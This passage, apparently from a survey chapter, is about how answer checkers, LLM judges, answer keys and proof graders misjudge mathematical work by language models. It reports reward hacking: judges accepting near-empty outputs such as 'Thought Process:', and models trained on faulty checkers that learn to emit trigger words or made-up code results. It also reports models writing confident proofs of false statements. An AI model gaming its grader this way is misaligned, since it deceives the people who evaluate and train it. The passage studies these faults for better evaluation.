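Certified rewrites show which errors a checker can make, but how often it makes them depends on what models write. Cai and colleagues counted the errors that a rule-based checker and a judge made on 500 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the problems in MATH-500. A judge is a language model that reads the response and decides whether it is correct.

| Errors on 500 outputs | Rule-based checker | LLM judge |
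|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 52 | 81 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 168 |
| Resulting error in the score, points | −10.4 | +17.4 |

If both checkers judged the same outputs, the model would score 27.8 points higher with the judge than with the rules.

Cai and colleagues report the counts as rates of 10.4%, 16.2% and 33.6% of all 500 outputs. These rates can't be used as $m$ and $f$ in the formula, because $m$ is a share of the right answers and $f$ is a share of the wrong ones. The counts do give lower bounds on both. The judge rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, so between 81 and 332 of the outputs were right. Its $m$ was therefore at least 81 out of 332, or 24%, and its $f$ at least 168 out of 419, or 40%. If 300 outputs were right, the judge's $m$ would be 27% and its $f$ 84%, and the rule-based checker's $m$ would be 17%.

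Their example of a false negative is a probability problem with the reference answer 448/15625. The model boxed 0.028672, which is exactly equal, but the rule-based checker rejected it because it wasn't written as a fraction. The rule-based reward that Cai and colleagues describe for training compares numerical values, so it should have accepted this answer. The 52 rejections may therefore come from a stricter checker than the one they trained with.

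Other work has found errors in the same direction. In a study covered by Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected between 7% and 14% of right answers on average. On general science questions, where answers are often phrases, they rejected between 42% and 65% of right answers.

Another audit in the same survey found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Xin calls this a false-negative rate, but it is a share of rejected responses, not of correct ones. Suppose a checker makes no false positives and rejects 1,000 responses, of which 385 are correct. If it also accepted 1,000 responses, $m$ is 385 out of 1,385, or 28%. If it accepted 9,000, $m$ is 4%. The same 38.5% can therefore describe a poor checker or a fairly good one.

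Mayilvahanan and colleagues needed problems that models really fail to solve, and a checker that keeps rejecting right answers would have supplied false examples. They went through outputs of DeepSeek's distilled 7B model and listed seven ways in which rule-based scoring goes wrong. Five concern where the answer stands and which of several answers the program reads:

- It reads only one of two valid values.
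- It takes an intermediate value instead of the final one.
- It lets a later wrong answer replace an earlier right one.
- It keeps an answer that the model went on to correct.
- It demands a prefix such as "Answer:".

The other two failures happen in the comparison. If the key is 3, 4, 5 and the order doesn't matter, a checker that compares the lists item by item will reject 5, 3, 4. If the key is the full option "C) 1000", a checker that requires an exact text match will reject a response that gives only the letter C.

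One entry on the list is debatable. Mayilvahanan and colleagues would accept a response that boxes the right answer, 42, and later boxes 84, but a program that accepts any match is too lenient.

They compared eight scoring programs used for training or evaluation. All eight failed on the multiple-choice case and seven on the reordered list. They removed most of the difficulty by choosing problems that are easy to check instead of writing a better checker. They kept only problems with whole-number answers and dropped any that were multiple-choice, contained Chinese text or relied on a picture. These filters cut the pool from 53,682 problems to 34,515.

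Many benchmarks avoid checker errors in this way, but they test less as a result. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) argue that scores on numerical and multiple-choice questions overstate what models can do, because the answer in much of real mathematics is a matrix, an inequality or a formula with several cases. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions with such answers, and Qwen3-235B's score fell from 69.3% to 55.6% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 69.1% to 62.9%. Some fall is expected, since choosing among ten options is easier than producing the answer. A checker for these problems has to recognise a matrix or a formula in many equivalent forms, which is the task rule-based programs do worst.

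### Language models as judges

A judge model given the reference answer can recognise equivalent forms that no programmer thought of. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify and o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference, and compared both with human labels. o3 was right in 94% of them. This is good evidence for using a strong judge on complicated answers, although a set of disagreements can't reveal errors that both checkers make.

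Cai and colleagues' judge, which produced 168 false positives, seems to belong to a different class, and their paper describes it as lightweight. In their example, a model had to compute the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which equals −50. The model copied the sum incorrectly and then wrote one empty box after another. The judge marked the response as correct, while the rule-based checker rejected it because an empty box doesn't match −50.

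Zhao and colleagues found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that a judge model may approve a response containing only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted such near-empty responses 80.6% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% of the time. OpenAI's models accepted them less often, averaging 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. These models are old, and the rates apply only to responses of this kind. Evaluators should still test newer judges on blank responses, single symbols and stock openings, because the test takes minutes and larger judges were not reliably better at rejecting such responses.

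Many judges are lenient, but not all. One scoring model in the survey accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, which is worse than the average rule-based checker in mathematics. Combining several judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. One study estimated that nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

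All of these judges decide only whether an answer is right. Judging the reasoning is a separate and harder job.

### When the same checker gives the rewards

If checker errors are random, the constant term $f$ in the formula raises every output's expected reward equally, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. The difference in expected reward between right and wrong outputs is multiplied by $1-f-m$, the same factor that shrinks a measured gain.

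Models can therefore learn from an unreliable checker, as long as its errors follow no pattern. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But tolerance varies by model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

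Real checkers make systematic errors, which a model can learn to trigger or avoid. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using sums of decimal numbers, where a program can always compute the right answer. They added specific faults to a correct checker, trained two small models with its rewards, and measured the models' true accuracy throughout training.

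One fault made the checker reject right answers in responses that contained a common formula marker. The models stopped using the marker and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. In another run, the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly all wrong answers, because the models had learned to get close. Since nearly every output earned the full reward, the models had little left to learn from, and their true accuracy stopped rising below the level reached with clean training.

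Other faults made the checker accept any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened their responses with it and mostly continued to reason correctly, although their accuracy levelled off early. When the word was "python", they began to write code followed by a made-up result and lost the ability to solve the problems. Gupta and Joshi report that one model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training.

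These faults were artificial and the task was narrow, but training has exposed the same kind of fault in real judges. When Zhao and colleagues used a susceptible judge to provide the reward, 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another study in the survey, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted.

Cai and colleagues trained four models once with rule-based rewards and once with rewards from an LLM judge, and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks.

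| Average accuracy on six benchmarks, % | Before RL | After RL with rule-based rewards | After RL with an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 |

The judge gave a worse result every time, although the difference for the distilled model is small enough to be chance. The Llama model ended below its starting point, which would be surprising if the judge's errors were random. A better judge can give a better result. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained four models on problems with complicated answers, using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, all four improved.

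A benchmark reveals the damage only if its checker doesn't have the same fault as the training checker. Suppose a model answers 30% of problems correctly both before and after training, but training teaches it a trick that raises $f$ from 0.05 to 0.95. With $m=0$, an evaluator who scores the benchmark with the training checker would see accuracy rise from 33.5% to 96.5%, and repeating the evaluation would show the same rise.

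False negatives cause a milder version of the same problem. The models that dropped the formula marker had learned to avoid rejection, and with the faulty checker that change alone would have raised their scores. The same effect may explain the scores of 48% and 57% in the invented example. Here the model hasn't learned anything harmful, and only the reported gain is wrong.

Different checking programs can have the same flaws. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' comparison, for example, the training framework TRL and the evaluation program LM-Eval both reject reordered lists. Aggarwal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the judge in training and o3 in evaluation. This is better than using one judge for both, but the two models come from the same company and may share some weaknesses.

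Cai and colleagues try to correct the training instead of the checker. They estimate $m$ by sending about a tenth of the rejected outputs to a small judge, then give accepted outputs a weight of $m$ and rejected ones a weight of $m-1$. This raised the six-benchmark averages by 1.4 to 2.4 points over rule-based rewards. Egashira and colleagues consider the correction effectively a change in the learning rate, and Cai and colleagues note that the correction disappears if the weights are standardised within each group, as GRPO normally does. The correction also assumes that the checker's errors don't depend on the text of the output, which is false once a model has learned to trigger false positives.

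### Wrong answers in the key

Even with a perfect extractor and checker, an evaluation will mark right answers wrong if the answer key is wrong. These errors affect the same problems for every model. A model that solved every problem on a 500-problem benchmark with ten wrong answers in its key would score only 98%. The loss is small for a weak model that would have failed those problems anyway, but for two strong models near the maximum score, it can be larger than the difference between them.

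A wrong key also gives credit for the wrong value. A model is unlikely to reach that value by working through the problem, unless the problem makes the author's mistake easy to repeat. A model that reproduces several of a key's wrong answers was probably trained on the key. Benchmark maintainers therefore have a reason to keep the old key when they correct it, since its known mistakes help detect memorisation.

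Hard benchmarks are difficult to get right because few people can check the answers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* in June 2026 as part of a correction to its benchmark of very difficult problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of these errors may be in a problem's wording rather than its answer, so the share of wrong answers may be lower than 42%. Scores from before and after the correction come from different tests, so an evaluator comparing an old model with a new one has to score both on the corrected version.

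Answer keys in training data have similar faults. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of training on deliberately wrong labels, which used answers that a checker had marked wrong. On inspection, 16.4% of them were right, because the reference answer was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form. Including these correct answers in training would make wrong labels seem less harmful than they are.

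Strong models can help find errors in an answer key. Mayilvahanan and colleagues gave each candidate problem for *MATH-Beyond* to o4-mini-high and GPT-5-Mini, with two attempts each, and kept it only if at least one model reproduced the reference answer. Few wrong answers would pass this filter, because a model would have to make the same mistake or remember it. But the filter also discards correctly answered problems that are too hard for both models. This was acceptable for *MATH-Beyond*, which was meant to be too hard for much smaller models, but it would leave few or no problems in a benchmark meant to be too hard for the best models.

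Checking the answers to a set of problems can miss other defects, such as duplicates. Mayilvahanan and colleagues print ten sample questions from their hardest subset, which has 41 problems, and one question appears twice with different difficulty ratings. The copies typeset the symbol for the natural numbers differently, so exact text matching would treat them as different problems.

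## Reading the reasoning behind right answers

To find faulty solutions, someone has to read the outputs that scored 1. If a model writes $N$ outputs, the checker accepts the answers in $M$ of them, and the reasoning is sound in $S$ of those $M$, then

$$\frac{S}{N}=\frac{M}{N}\times\frac{S}{M}.$$

The share of problems a model solves properly is its accuracy multiplied by the share of its right answers that have sound reasoning. If a model has an accuracy of 60% and a quarter of its right answers come from faulty reasoning, it solves only 45% of the problems properly.

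### Wrong paths to right answers

Some solutions skip a step that the answer depends on. One MATH problem asks for the largest possible value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$ when $f(x)=ax^2+bx+c$ stays between −1 and 1 for every $x$ from 0 to 1. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, print an attempt by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model assumed that $f$ takes the values 1, −1 and 1 at 0, ½ and 1. This gives $8x^2-8x+1$ and a sum of 17. It checked that this quadratic meets the condition and declared 17 the maximum, which is correct. But the check shows only that 17 is possible. The missing step is short:

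$$a=2f(0)-4f(\tfrac12)+2f(1),\qquad b=-3f(0)+4f(\tfrac12)-f(1),\qquad c=f(0).$$

Each value of $f$ lies between −1 and 1, so $|a|$ and $|b|$ are at most 8 and $|c|$ is at most 1.

A misused theorem or rule can also lead to the right answer. The rule $\log(x^2)=2\log x$ holds only for positive $x$. Suppose the problem is to find the largest solution of $\log_{10}(x^2)=2$. A model that applies the rule without checking the sign gets $\log_{10}x=1$ and answers 10, which is right. It misses the solution −10, but this doesn't affect the answer because −10 is the smaller solution. If the problem were to find the number of solutions, the same working would give 1 instead of 2.

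Models also guess patterns from small cases. In one triangular array, every row after the first begins and ends with 1, and each number inside a row is 1 more than the sum of the two above it. The problem asks for the last digit of the sum of row 2023. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet listed cases until the sum of row 21 ended in the same digit as the sum of row 1, then claimed without proof that the pattern repeats. The pattern does repeat, but one match isn't enough to prove it. For example, the sums of rows 2 and 4 are 2 and 12, which end in the same digit, but the sums of the next rows, 3 and 5, are 5 and 27, which don't. A proof needs the fact that the last digit of each sum depends only on the last digits of the previous sum and of the row number, both of which are the same for rows 1 and 21.

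Errors can cancel each other. AIME problems often ask for $m+n$, where $m/n$ is a fraction in lowest terms. A model that finds a probability of 9/20 when the true value is 7/22 still gives the correct answer, 29, because its numerator is too large by 2 and its denominator is too small by 2.

Some correct answers appear without a derivation. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, describe a solution that set up a wrong equation, solved it to get $x=-827$ and gave the correct $x=73$ on the next line. On an AIME problem about pairs of subsets, Llama-3.1-70B wrote seven steps under headings, describing work such as deriving and simplifying a formula without doing any of it, and then boxed the correct answer, 245.

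These types overlap. Wang and colleagues classify the mistake in the quadratic example as a logical error because the model made an unjustified assumption, but a reader could equally call it a skipped step.

Readers also disagree about errors that don't change the answer. In another MATH problem, a model needed the whole-number part of $\sqrt[3]{4}+\sqrt[3]{2}+1$. It gave the sum as 3.31758 instead of about 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way. Wang and colleagues present this as a faulty solution, although they also let their annotators ignore minor errors that don't affect the answer. Mang and colleagues have a separate category for such errors and count them. The rate of faulty solutions therefore depends on the marking rules as well as on the model.

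### Human audits of right answers

Wang and colleagues studied six open models from 2024, three general Llama models and three Qwen models that specialise in mathematics. They used 100 problems from MATH, 90 from three years of AIME and 100 from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. Annotators read the solutions step by step and marked a solution with a right answer as faulty if they found a jump in reasoning, a logical error, a calculation error or a misunderstood concept.

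Every combination tested produced faulty solutions, and the largest Qwen model produced them at a higher rate on harder benchmarks. On AIME, the general models had much higher rates than the mathematical ones. Even the 1.5B Qwen model had a lower rate than the 70B Llama model, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to whether the reasoning behind a right answer is sound. None of the six models writes the very long reasoning typical of newer systems, so the study can't show how common the problem is in those systems.

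Mang and colleagues used RLVR to train Qwen3-4B-Base, with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise, then collected four outputs for each of 170 problems. Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted a list of fault types, and four doctoral students read the solutions and revised the list. The most common fault was ignoring the conditions of an operation (34 cases), such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero. It was followed by numerical coincidences (22), patterns guessed from a few cases (21), answers without a derivation (21), unproven assumptions (18) and harmless errors (15).

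The annotators also read solutions by a second version of the model, which Mang and colleagues trained to reason more carefully. The table combines both versions and includes the number of solutions that Gemini flagged as faulty.

| Benchmark | Right answers read | Faulty according to people | Faulty according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 316 | 44 (14%) | 94 (30%) |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 (41%) | 36 (51%) |
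| AMC 2023 | 236 | 107 (45%) | 122 (52%) |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 (53%) | 136 (58%) |

On the three harder benchmarks, people found faults in the reasoning behind 41 to 53% of right answers. The order of the three is uncertain because each problem has several outputs and AIME has only 71 right answers. These rates are high, but they come from a 4B model after a short training run, judged by a strict standard that counts harmless errors. If harmless errors make up about the same share here as in the list of error types, excluding them would lower the rates by roughly a ninth.

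### Selecting among more samples

A natural remedy is to generate many solutions and keep the best. In best-of-$N$ selection, a second model scores each of $N$ solutions and the evaluator keeps the highest-scoring one. Weighted voting adds the scores of all solutions that give the same answer and picks the answer with the largest total. Wang and colleagues then read the highest-scoring solution with that answer. They also tested two search methods in which the scoring model guides the solution step by step.

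Accuracy and the share of outputs with both a right answer and sound reasoning generally rose with $N$ under all these methods, but the gap between them persisted.

More samples help only if some of them are sound and the scoring model rates those above the faulty ones. If a model always reaches a certain answer by assuming the unproven bound, the highest-scoring solution will make the same assumption. Voting has another weakness, because a hundred faulty solutions that agree on the right answer give it strong support. Counting a problem as solved when any one sample has the right answer accepts even more faulty solutions.

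### Faulty solutions from leading models

Mang and colleagues also tested whether stronger models make the same mistakes. They collected 32 problems that their answer-trained 4B model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always with a faulty solution. They gave each problem once to four leading models of September 2025, and people read the outputs.

| Model | Faulty solutions among right answers | Share, % |
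|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4 of 29 | 13.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 8 of 27 | 29.6 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet-thinking | 11 of 26 | 42.3 |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 | 48.0 |

These rates come from problems selected because they offer an easy wrong route to the right answer, so the same models would probably have lower rates on an ordinary benchmark. The samples are also small. GPT-5-thinking had 4 faults in 29, which gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 31% for its rate on such problems.

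Some of the faults are subtle. One problem asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy

$$(1+2a)(2+2b)(2a+b)=32ab .$$

Claude found the pair $a=\tfrac12$, $b=1$ by trial, reported that a few other attempts had failed, and concluded that it was the only solution. GPT-5 simplified without considering that a denominator could be zero. A sound solution applies the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to each bracket, which shows that the left side is never smaller than the right and equals it only at that pair.

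In another problem, four points lie on a line, and every model overlooked that they could come in different orders. A lenient marker might accept a solution that covers only the order in which the problem names them. The annotators also found o4-mini's solutions so brief that they were hard to assess, and Mang and colleagues think this may have raised its rate. A solution that leaves out steps is faulty as written, but the model may have done the missing work without showing it.

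### Rewarding the reasoning

If rewards for right answers also reinforce faulty solutions, developers could reward the reasoning instead. Mang and colleagues did this with rubrics, marking schemes written for individual problems.

Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. The example rubric it was given is for a proof that four points form a square. It gives 1 point for the plan, 6 for checking the necessary properties and 3 for the conclusion. A solution that shows only four equal sides can't get full marks, because a rhombus has those too. The rubric has to accept any valid method. Gemini then marked a large set of solutions, and a 4B model learned to predict its marks. That model supplied the rewards for training another copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, so a mark of 7 out of 10 became a reward of 0.7.

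The marking model was useful but imperfect. Of the solutions it gave 0 points, 98.2% were faulty, but so were 17.6% of those it gave all 10 points.

With Gemini as the judge, the share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one right and sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% with answer rewards to 62.6% with rubric rewards. Answers without a derivation fell from 175 to 50, and ignored conditions fell from 232 to 113. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed derivations. These counts exclude faulty solutions that Gemini had given full marks, so they cover only the faults that a rubric reward could have reduced.

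Human readers found a smaller change. They judged 152 of the answer-trained model's 403 right answers to have faulty solutions (37.7%), compared with 153 of 457 for the rubric-trained model (33.5%). The 4.2-point difference is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 3.3, even if every output is treated as independent. The number of sound solutions rose from 251 to 304, so the rubric-trained model is probably better at solving problems, but its right answers weren't clearly more trustworthy. Its faults may have become less serious, which these totals can't show because they count a harmless slip the same as an unsupported answer.

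Gemini wrote the rubrics, marked the training examples and judged the results, which could have favoured the rubric-trained model. The human labels show no sign of this, since Gemini wrongly flagged 17% of that model's sound solutions and 16% of the other model's.

### Proofs without a final answer

A proof problem gives the statement to prove, so a model can't earn the marks by guessing the answer. At the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), contestants write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 gave the right answer to about 80% of AIME 2024 problems. *Proof or Bluff* (2025), by Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, tested models on that year's USAMO, and the best model released before the contest scored just below 5%, or about 2 of 42 points. This contrast somewhat exaggerates the models' weakness in reasoning, because USAMO problems are much harder than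 AIME problems.

That result is now out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) presents newer results from MathArena, an evaluation platform run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. For USAMO 2026, several language models graded the proofs, and people then reviewed every solution. The last column below comes from a separate test in which the researchers asked models to prove 87 false statements, made by altering claims in recent research papers. A model passed if it identified the statement as false or reported that it couldn't prove it.

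| Model | Final-answer competitions, % | USAMO 2026 proofs, % | False statements it did not claim to prove, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3 | 95.2 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8 | 74.4 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1 | 60.7 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5 | 51.2 | 13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | 47.0 | 4.5 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1 | 44.6 | 9.2 |

At this level, the two strongest models no longer do worse on proofs than on answers. They score higher on proofs, but apparently only because the answer scores include problems chosen for being extremely hard. On AIME 2026 and another ordinary competition, GPT-5.5 answered 97% of the problems correctly, which is about the same as its proof score. The other five models still score 11 to 31 points lower on proofs. Six problems are too few to rank similar models, as *Beyond Benchmarks* acknowledges, but the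 rise from 5% to 98% is far too large to be chance.

Official contest juries have confirmed the trend. The organisers of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates agreed to mark proofs they knew came from language models. A DeepSeek model working within a larger system for writing and checking proofs scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants.

In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their models had scored 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best systems had scored 35 a year earlier. *Două modele AI au obținut 100% la cel mai prestigios concurs* (HotNews.ro, 2026) reports that only 7 of this year's 666 human contestants got full marks.

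An investor reported four more perfect scores on the same problems, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Jurnalul.ro's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) points out that the organisers marked only the two Chinese entries, while agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked the other four. Those four scores are therefore weaker evidence, though not necessarily wrong.

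The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) used a stricter procedure on the same six problems. A proof earned full marks only if it was complete, and no marks if an essential step was unproved. A model other than the writer audited each proof, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in both Anthropic's own coding agent and AutoFyn, the tool that the report presents. GLM 5.2, an open model, scored 20.7 points in its developer's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn. The AutoFyn developers have an obvious interest in the GLM 5.2 comparison. None of the weaker models solved Problem 3 in any of their 18 runs with either kind of agent.

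The false statements reveal a weakness that contests can't. A contest asks for proofs of true statements, so a model isn't penalized for always claiming success. Any proof of a false statement must contain an error, yet GPT-5.4, which scored 95.2% on USAMO, offered one for about 62% of the false statements. Even GPT-5.5 did so for 28%. A model that writes excellent proofs of true statements can therefore still produce convincing but invalid proofs of false ones.

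### A logic task with every step checked

Rewarding a model for right answers doesn't always lead to faulty reasoning. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* includes an audit of a Qwen3-4B model that received rewards only for right final answers in the required format. Each of its synthetic logic problems gave a list of facts and rules, such as "if Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal", and four candidate conclusions, only one of which follows. A program generated the problems with invented words, so the model couldn't rely on what it knew about real animals.

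The researchers drew four outputs for each of 500 new problems, and 1,768 of the 2,000 had the right answer. A parser extracted every plain assertion from those outputs, leaving out hypotheticals that began with words such as "suppose". A theorem prover then tested whether each assertion followed from the facts and rules. For comparison, the researchers audited a second model that had learned by imitating correct proofs.

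| Right outputs only | Trained on final answers | Trained to imitate proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs audited | 1,768 | 1,941 |
| Assertions per output | 50.5 | 6.6 |
| Assertions that follow from the facts and rules, % | 94.6 | 98.2 |
| Outputs that explicitly derive the chosen answer, % | 96.5 | 97.7 |
| Outputs whose earlier assertions support the answer, % | 89.4 | 97.7 |

The last row shows the strictest test, which 10.6% of the answer-trained model's outputs with the right answer failed. The researchers regard this as an upper limit on the share of unsupported answers, because the test also fails outputs that correctly eliminate the other three options or skip an obvious step.

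The 94.6% is a share of assertions, not solutions, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Outputs average 50.5 assertions, of which about 2.7 don't follow. If these errors fell at random, about 94% of outputs would contain at least one. They may instead be concentrated in a few bad outputs, or occur in branches the model later abandoned. The test also passes lucky guesses, because an assertion can follow from the facts without following from anything the model has written.

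Even so, an unsupported share of at most 10.6% is much lower than the 37.7% share of faulty solutions from Mang and colleagues' answer-trained model. The standards for judging the reasoning differ, but differences between the tasks probably also explain part of the gap. The logic problems offer few shortcuts. Each wrong option differs from the right one only by a single altered or missing premise, so working out the proof is the most reliable way to earn the reward. In a competition problem, a model can often make a good guess from small cases. The audit therefore shows that rewarding right answers can produce mostly sound reasoning in a task built to prevent shortcuts, but not that it does so in ordinary mathematics, where no program can check each sentence so easily.

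### People, language models and proof checkers

The studies use three kinds of reader, which differ in what they cost and in the errors they make.

Human readers are still the standard against which researchers judge other ways of checking reasoning. Mang and colleagues paid their annotators $27.50 an hour. At that rate, and at ten minutes per solution, reading 680 solutions would take 113 hours and cost about $3,100. People's mathematical knowledge also limits what they can check. Although the annotators could search the web and consult language models, the team had to discard four problems that were too hard for the annotators or whose solutions they couldn't interpret with confidence.

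Language models are much cheaper per solution, but they can flag too many sound solutions. Gemini-2.5-Pro missed only 9 of the 304 solutions that people judged faulty, but wrongly flagged 93 of the 555 that people judged sound. Mang and colleagues report a precision of 98.1%, which is the share of solutions Gemini passed that people also judged sound. But people also judged 24% of the solutions it flagged to be sound. On MATH-500, where few solutions were faulty, more than half of its flags were wrong. Gemini was prompted to look for "imprecise points" as well as errors, which may explain some of the wrong flags.

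In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota (2026) saw similar behaviour in six newer model configurations that marked an undergraduate exam. The models sometimes deducted too many points and missed valid partial reasoning in a preliminary round, so Sapkota added a more liberal marking policy.

Other models are too lenient. *Beyond Benchmarks* gives the USAMO 2026 scores that three individual judges would have awarded.

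| Score awarded, % | After human review | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4's proofs | 95.2 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs | 74.4 | 74.4 | 80.4 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6's proofs | 47.0 | 47.0 | 58.9 | 66.1 |

The lenient judges helped the weaker models most, as a checker with many false positives would. Claude wrongly awarded about 23% of the points that should have been deducted, both for Gemini's proofs and for its own, so it didn't favour itself. Gemini wrongly awarded 44% for its own proofs and 36% for Claude's, so it may have a small bias towards its own. With Gemini as the judge, the 27-point difference between the two models shrinks to 20.

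GPT-5.4 and the combined jury came within a point of the reviewed scores for all three models. This agreement is very good, but the reviewers started from the jury's marks and may have stayed close to them in doubtful cases. The older models that Wang and colleagues tested on 453 solutions did much worse, and even GPT-4o was poor at finding faults.

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof, which the solver must write in a formal language, only if every step follows from the rules. Its verdict is the same each time and isn't affected by fatigue or confident prose. But formal proofs are hard to write. GPT-5.5, the best model on MathArena's set of 41 research-level statements, produced accepted proofs for 17% of them. Systems built for such work can cost over $50 per problem. A model may fail only because it couldn't express a sound argument in Lean, so the 17% can't be read as the share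 of problems it can solve.

Formal checking also requires someone to judge, before any proof is checked, whether the formal statement matches the original problem. If the two differ slightly, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. MathArena therefore had a human expert check every translated statement and used an additional program to stop models from changing a statement's meaning through syntax tricks.

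| Reader | Main cost | Agreement | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Hours of expert time | Depends on how they treat small gaps | Mistakes on problems near the limit of their knowledge |
| Language models | One or more model calls per solution | 88% with people for Gemini-2.5-Pro in Mang and colleagues' study | Too harsh on imprecise wording, or too lenient with plausible gaps |
| Lean | Writing the formal proof | Identical on every run | Sound arguments that nobody has formalised, and mistranslated statements |

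### Sound reasoning and the source of the answer

A reader can judge whether a solution supports its answer, but not whether the model used that solution to reach it. To test this, Mang and colleagues made their answer-trained model write only the final answer and collected its 64 most likely attempts. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time.

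The figure was 83% for problems the model had answered without a derivation, compared with 63% for problems where its solution had other faults. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many of the answers it gave without a derivation, but they call the link a correlation. The model might also have estimated some answers from features of the problem.

Whatever the cause, a model that can produce the right answer without any working can also write a sound derivation that ends at an answer it already had. To an annotator, Gemini or Lean, this text would look the same as a derivation the model had used to find the answer. Either would satisfy someone who only needs a valid proof, but the difference matters to an evaluator who wants to predict how the model will do on unfamiliar problems, because the model may have been able to write the derivation only because it already knew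 the answer.

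## Sampling many outputs for each problem

Sampling a few hundred outputs for the same problem, instead of one, shows how often a model solves it, whether it ever does, and whether its wrong answers match. Researchers mostly use repeated sampling to find out whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

### From pass@1 to pass@k

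The metric for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ outputs has an accepted answer. If an evaluator has drawn $n$ outputs for a problem and the checker accepted $c$ of them, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} .$$

The denominator counts the ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ outputs, and the numerator counts the choices that contain no accepted answer. With one accepted answer among 10 outputs, 126 of the 252 possible sets of five miss it, so pass@5 is 50%. Averaging this estimate over all problems gives the benchmark's pass@k. The simpler formula $1-(1-c/n)^k$ gives 41% in the same example and is too low on average.

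Suppose one model solves every problem with chance 0.1, while another always solves the same 40% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Invented example | pass@1, % | pass@5, % | pass@32, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every problem with chance 0.1 | 10 | 41.0 | 96.6 |
| Always solves 40% of the problems | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The consistent model is the better choice for someone who will take only one answer per problem. With a way to recognise a right answer, such as a proof checker, a user could get correct answers to nearly every problem from the erratic model. Without one, the user cannot achieve the 96.6% because they do not know which of the 32 answers to keep.

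### Base models that catch up

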